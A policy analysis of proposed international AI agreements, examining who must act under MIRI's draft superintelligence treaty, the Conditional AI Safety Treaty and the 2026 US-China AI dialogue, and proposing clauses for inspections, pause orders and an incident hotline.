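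The Paris Agreement suggests a compromise. Each member "shall" submit a climate target every five years, but chooses the target itself. Nearly every country joined, though some submitted weak targets. Drafters of an AI agreement can likewise use "shall" for procedures such as declaring, visiting and reporting, and leave states more freedom over the substance of their commitments. This suits the example agreement, which consists almost entirely of procedures and sets no limit on training. The United States and China might still not sign.

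A second worry is that a state will withdraw from a treaty if it cannot avoid an inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 after the IAEA's Hans Blix requested an inspection, but no clause had required him to request it. North Korea was reacting to the prospect of exposure, and a vaguer treaty would have prevented that only if the agency had not asked to inspect.

The wording of the exit clause matters more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, and in January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. The example agreement should restart the full notice period whenever a government renews its notice. Monitoring should continue until that period ends, and the secretariat should complete any open investigation. A government could still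 expel the inspectors, but doing so during the notice period would violate the agreement.

The last objection is that a fixed duty forces officials to act on weak evidence. This would be serious if the rewritten clause required them to punish, but it requires only a visit, and penalties need a separate ruling with a higher standard of proof. Vague wording does not prevent hasty action either, as the invasion of Iraq after Resolution 1441 showed.

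Most inspections would nevertheless find nothing. With the error rates assumed earlier, honest operators would receive about five of the seven inspections in a year when one site cheated for four weeks. Every inspection order should therefore state that it results from a number in the records and is not an accusation, so that an operator whose sensor failed does not also have to defend its reputation.

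## Checking current AI proposals for unassigned duties

A duty table can also be used to check other people's proposals. One of the most detailed is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have governments halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task.

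MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the Shanghai laboratory's planned run would be 300 times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, all by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general tracks chips and coordinates monitoring, but either Council member can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration for governments to negotiate, and leave many details to annexes.

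*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a set amount of training computation, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The US-China AI dialogue contains no rules on training, but the two governments use it to discuss AI risks officially.

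| Text | Task | Holder | Must the holder act? | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Register chip clusters | Each government | Yes, within 120 days | No substitute |
| MIRI's draft | Declare a run above 10^22 FLOP | The government with jurisdiction over it | Yes, before the start | No substitute |
| MIRI's draft | Approve that run | American and Chinese inspectors | No, and either may refuse | The run may not start |
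| MIRI's draft | Order a challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | No | No inspection |
| MIRI's draft | Pause a run | The Coalition Technical Body, subject to veto | No | The run continues |
| MIRI's draft | Find a violation | The Executive Council | No | No finding |
| MIRI's draft | Respond to a violation | The Executive Council or any member state | No | The violation continues |
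| MIRI's draft | Change thresholds in an emergency | The director-general | No | The old thresholds remain |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause dangerous development | The network of institutes | It has "authority" to | Development continues |
| US-China AI dialogue | Hold the next round | The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier | Both governments have promised to | No substitute |
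| US-China AI dialogue | Warn of a serious AI incident | Senior officials, until a dedicated channel works | Agreed in principle | The other government may find out too late |

In MIRI's draft, governments have firm duties to control the chips and companies on their own territory, but other states' responses to a government that cheats are almost entirely optional.

### Blocking a challenge inspection

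Under Article X of MIRI's draft, any member may ask for a challenge inspection. The Council must consider the request but has no deadline, and an inspection needs the consensus of the Council's members. Neither Article X nor the rules on the Council bar a suspected member from taking part in that decision. If American satellites found the data centre in Inner Mongolia, China could stop the inspection by voting against it.

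Scher and colleagues say they modelled this mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept the right to request an inspection but dropped the rule that bars the accused from voting. They also reversed the default, so that inaction prevents an inspection.

An accused state outside the Council, such as India, could not block the inspection itself, but a single ally on the Council could. Every inspected state also has to approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved names for this purpose, but the draft has no fallback if a state rejects everyone.

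Once the Council has called for an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

### Approving and pausing training runs

MIRI's draft has the opposite default for new training runs. A run above 10^22 FLOP may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, have approved it in writing, so it cannot begin if either inspector is absent.

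This rule would cover small projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. That many chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If laboratories worldwide proposed 5,000 such runs a year and each one took both inspectors two days, the work would occupy about 94 full-time inspectors, nearly as many as the OPCW has. The inspectors have no deadline for their decision, so either government could delay its rival's research by employing too few of them.

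Scher and colleagues would probably accept such delays, because they consider postponing a model a minor loss compared with the risk of human extinction. A government that disagreed would want a deadline, perhaps 10 days, after which a second inspector from an approved list could decide.

Stopping a run that has already started is harder. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body "can" order a pause but does not have to. The United States or China could then veto an order against its own laboratory. The other country's inspector must approve the run at the start, but the draft does not mention a right to withdraw that approval.

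Article VII has a stricter rule that chips "must be powered off" if the technical body judges that it cannot adequately verify how they are being used. This is a good default, because an operator gains nothing by making its work impossible to check. But the sentence does not identify who switches the chips off, and a Council member might veto the judgement that triggers the rule.

The director-general's emergency power to change thresholds for thirty days has a similar weakness. The general right to veto the technical body's decisions has no exception for emergencies, so a member could apparently cancel an emergency change on the first day. The draft also appears to let emergency changes lapse after thirty days if the Council does nothing, while ordinary changes stay in force unless a member vetoes them.

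If nobody updated the thresholds, they would soon allow more capable models to be trained. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit could match one that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft's ban on research into more efficient training is meant to slow this, but such research is harder to monitor than data centres.

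### Who has to enforce MIRI's draft

Each government must prevent forbidden AI development within its borders and create or empower an agency that penalises researchers who break the research restrictions. A government that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report and halt it. This works against a company acting in secret, but if the government ordered the run, it is responsible for stopping its own project.

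The draft does not require any state to act against a violation in another country. If the Council finds a violation, it "can take actions" such as requiring more monitoring, demanding that the violator give up hardware, or calling for sanctions. An accused Council member could block the finding. The draft requires consensus only for "proactive" decisions, a term it does not define, but the accused member could also block a majority vote because the Council has only two members and a majority requires both.

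Article XII lets states act without the Council. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member "may undertake" protective actions, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, sanctions and other milder measures come first. The acting state must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

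The other members have very few duties. If the violator is outside the agreement, each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures against it, so a government can comply by doing nothing. If the violator is a fellow member, the others must only refrain from reprisals against a state that takes measured action. With fifty members, this would be a volunteer's dilemma, since each could wait for another to act and the one that acted might have to start a war.

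The Council reviews every protective action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, a member that had bombed an innocent country's data centre by mistake could block a finding against itself. The same rule could protect a country that breaks the agreement.

### What independent checking makes up for

The main safeguard against a blocked Council is that the United States and China each run their own verification effort. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Neither government then has to rely on the director-general's conclusions.

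This makes up for a slow or biased technical body and should work well at declared sites, where all members accept continuous monitoring. That monitoring may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, and it continues without a Council vote.

Independent checking cannot replace access to an undeclared site. American analysts might see the cooling equipment in Inner Mongolia in satellite images and learn from an informant what the chips were doing. The draft would help informants come forward by requiring members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection. But without access, the analysts could not count the chips or copy the logs. China would deny the charge, and other governments would have to decide whether to trust American intelligence, as they did in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

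Scher and colleagues deliberately do not oblige anyone to spy, because they argue that states already have a strong incentive to watch anyone who could build superintelligence. This is convincing for two rivals watching each other, since neither can leave the job to somebody else, but less so for third countries, which the United States and China could each wait for the other to watch.

If China vetoed an inspection, the draft would still have allowed the United States to impose sanctions or use force. But without the inspection, the United States could not confirm its evidence or establish whether either response was justified.

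### Repairing MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would probably defend the veto as necessary to get both countries into the agreement. They write that the Council's distribution of power reflects geopolitical realities, and that keeping the Council small makes decisions faster. Requiring consensus also prevents either government from relaxing the limits alone. They also assume that leaders would sign only once they believed that superintelligence built by anyone would endanger everyone, in which case cheating would look like a mistake to those leaders.

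These are good reasons to require consensus for loosening the limits, but not for inspections. Leaders who shared this fear would seldom veto an inspection, but the consensus rule matters most when a government no longer shares that fear or has convinced itself that its own project is safe.

The inspection clause needs only a small change. As in the example agreement, a challenge inspection could go ahead unless every Council member voted within 12 hours to cancel it. Similarly, changing "can" to "shall" in the clause on pause orders could make them mandatory once the monitoring data passed a stated limit.

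The technical body also needs protection from deadlock. The Council appoints the body's director-general and adopts its budget by consensus, so one member could block either decision and leave the body without a leader or money. The agreement could let the serving director-general stay until a successor takes over, and carry the previous year's budget forward.

Enforcement is harder to fix. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in their chip clusters, so that each could permanently shut off the other's. They suggest this to discourage countries from leaving, but it would also provide the missing enforcer, since either government could stop a forbidden run without a vote or an air strike.

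In a crisis over Taiwan, either government could use the switches to cripple an economy that depended on AI, and a hacker might do so at any time. The switches would also be no use against the hidden cluster in Inner Mongolia, because nobody would have installed them there. Scher and colleagues left the switches out of the treaty text and chose what they call minimal deterrence methods instead.

### Safety institutes with the authority to pause

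Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the network of institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The network consists of separate national bodies, so the treaty would have to specify which institute examines a given laboratory and who takes over if that institute fails to act. The treaty would depend on national regulators if only the American institute could pause American laboratories, but if any institute could pause any laboratory, each might wait for another to take the political risk.

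A treaty that gave this network power over the Shanghai laboratory would need China to join the network first. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. A group of Chinese institutions did form a counterpart in 2025.

The trigger is also difficult to apply because deciding what counts as "unacceptable" risk requires judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests behind it are immature. Small changes in how a tester words a question can substantially alter the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

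Their review describes two views of who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests designing tests that would persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence of safety. If the tests are inconclusive, development by default continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

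A trial like Righetti's would give the institutes a clear trigger, but it would probably take months, by which time the developer might have finished training. Putting the burden of proof on developers would avoid that delay, but it would also stop many harmless models, since nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe.

Proposals also differ widely on where to set compute thresholds and how to update them. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a limit of 10^21 FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests a threshold 10,000 times higher. Heim and Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months, which is too often for a diplomatic conference. The EU AI Act assigns updates to the AI Office, a more practical model because the office has permanent staff.

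Scholefield and colleagues would probably reply that their treaty is meant to be flexible, combining measures that governments can adopt now with a structure that adapts to new research. That is a fair reason to leave the tests unspecified, but a weaker one for not saying who has to act on the results, because further research on evaluations will not settle that.

### Rational restraint still needs named auditors

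In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online law and security journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited".

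An agreement based on this model would have to specify who verifies, who receives the reports, and who chooses and pays the auditor.

Martin and Kelly could reply that if restraint is rational, both governments will want to fill these posts, since each gains from seeing that the other complies. This is persuasive for checking a rival but less so for punishing a violation, which also harms the government that imposes the punishment.

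### What the United States and China have agreed

The current dialogue grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would establish an AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would start discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

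Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats it as significant that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington issued no parallel statement. Shortly before the first session in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, still noted a report denying that AI discussions would take place.

The session did take place during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying it was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

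At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They still used different names for the forum. Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

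In a speech in November, Bessent said the two countries were creating a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on 16 November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

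Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In Xinhua's more general account, which Rediff quotes, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI remains under human control. Neither account mentions anyone who would check compliance.

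United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. Whether they met that day is unconfirmed. In his 3 December article, Trager called the two countries' efforts to cooperate on AI safety weak and said mutual distrust overshadowed their talks.

### What still has no owner

Bessent and He are responsible for leading the talks, but an emergency channel also needs someone to answer it at all hours. Neither Xinhua's announcement nor Bessent's speech, as Sputnik reported it, named an office to send or receive warnings, defined a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. They also named no agency on either side to handle the exchange of testing practices.

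For the 2024 talks in Geneva, Washington had instead chosen the White House National Security Council and the State Department to lead its side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry and internet regulator were among the agencies supporting the Chinese side. The writer thought Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise overall relations, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of security and technology.

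Putting trade officials in charge has advantages, since Bessent and He already meet regularly and have direct access to their leaders. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt discussions of AI accidents.

American policy on chip supply may also complicate the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that they promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups. The supplier protocol in the example agreement would need some of the same countries, but it would have to allow for enforcing a promise made by either side.

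### Proposals for running the dialogue

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest which offices could run a US-China incident channel. The State Department could lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with the main developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead. They chose civilian agencies because military channels are especially vulnerable to political disputes.

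Existing hotlines between the United States and China show the problem. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

Elmgren and Koh want the new channel to be voluntary and limited to technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions, loss of control and stolen models. It would not be used to assign blame. If criticized for leaving out duties, they would probably reply that neither government would join a channel with enforceable commitments, and that a voluntary one would take few resources and could start soon.

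*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a broader forum with a coordinating group and subgroups, each with its own lead agencies. The forum would define AI incidents, share information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. This covers most of the tasks the official announcements left open.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that they met in November 2026 and agreed on topics for 2027. Such a forum can last, but it can also be interrupted, as when China cancelled its meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

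Asia Society would probably warn that naming agencies is only a start. It argues that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than strategic mistrust, because agencies have overlapping mandates and neither country has a fully mature system for governing frontier AI. A lead agency therefore also needs the power to get information from the others.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that governments should not treat the US-China dialogue like arms control negotiations, and that even agreed red lines are too much to expect from its next phase. It recommends using the dialogue to build lasting ties between technical experts in the main agencies instead. A poll in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* supports this caution. Experts who had taken part in official US-China dialogues gave only two of twelve possible topics,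 one of them nuclear risk, a better than 50% chance of productive talks.

A narrow agenda makes duties easier to assign. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests organising the discussion around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Each government could name one lead agency for each subject, so that a warning about a stolen model would not have to go through the officials negotiating tariffs.

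Even a voluntary channel could include one firm duty. Sending a warning may reveal a company's secrets or embarrass a government, but acknowledging one reveals almost nothing, and unanswered calls have been a recurring problem. The governments could therefore leave the decision to send a warning voluntary and agree on this clause:

> Each government shall keep a duty office staffed at all hours and shall acknowledge any warning of an AI incident within one hour. If it does not, the sender shall pass the warning to the other government's embassy, which shall deliver it within another hour.

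Keeping two people on duty at all times would take about ten staff in each country, but they could pass on only what their own government knew. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' systems for reporting incidents at home are underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for them to mature would take too long. Under the White House accord, the American companies' auditors report to the companies' own boards, so the State Department might first hear of an incident from the Chinese government.
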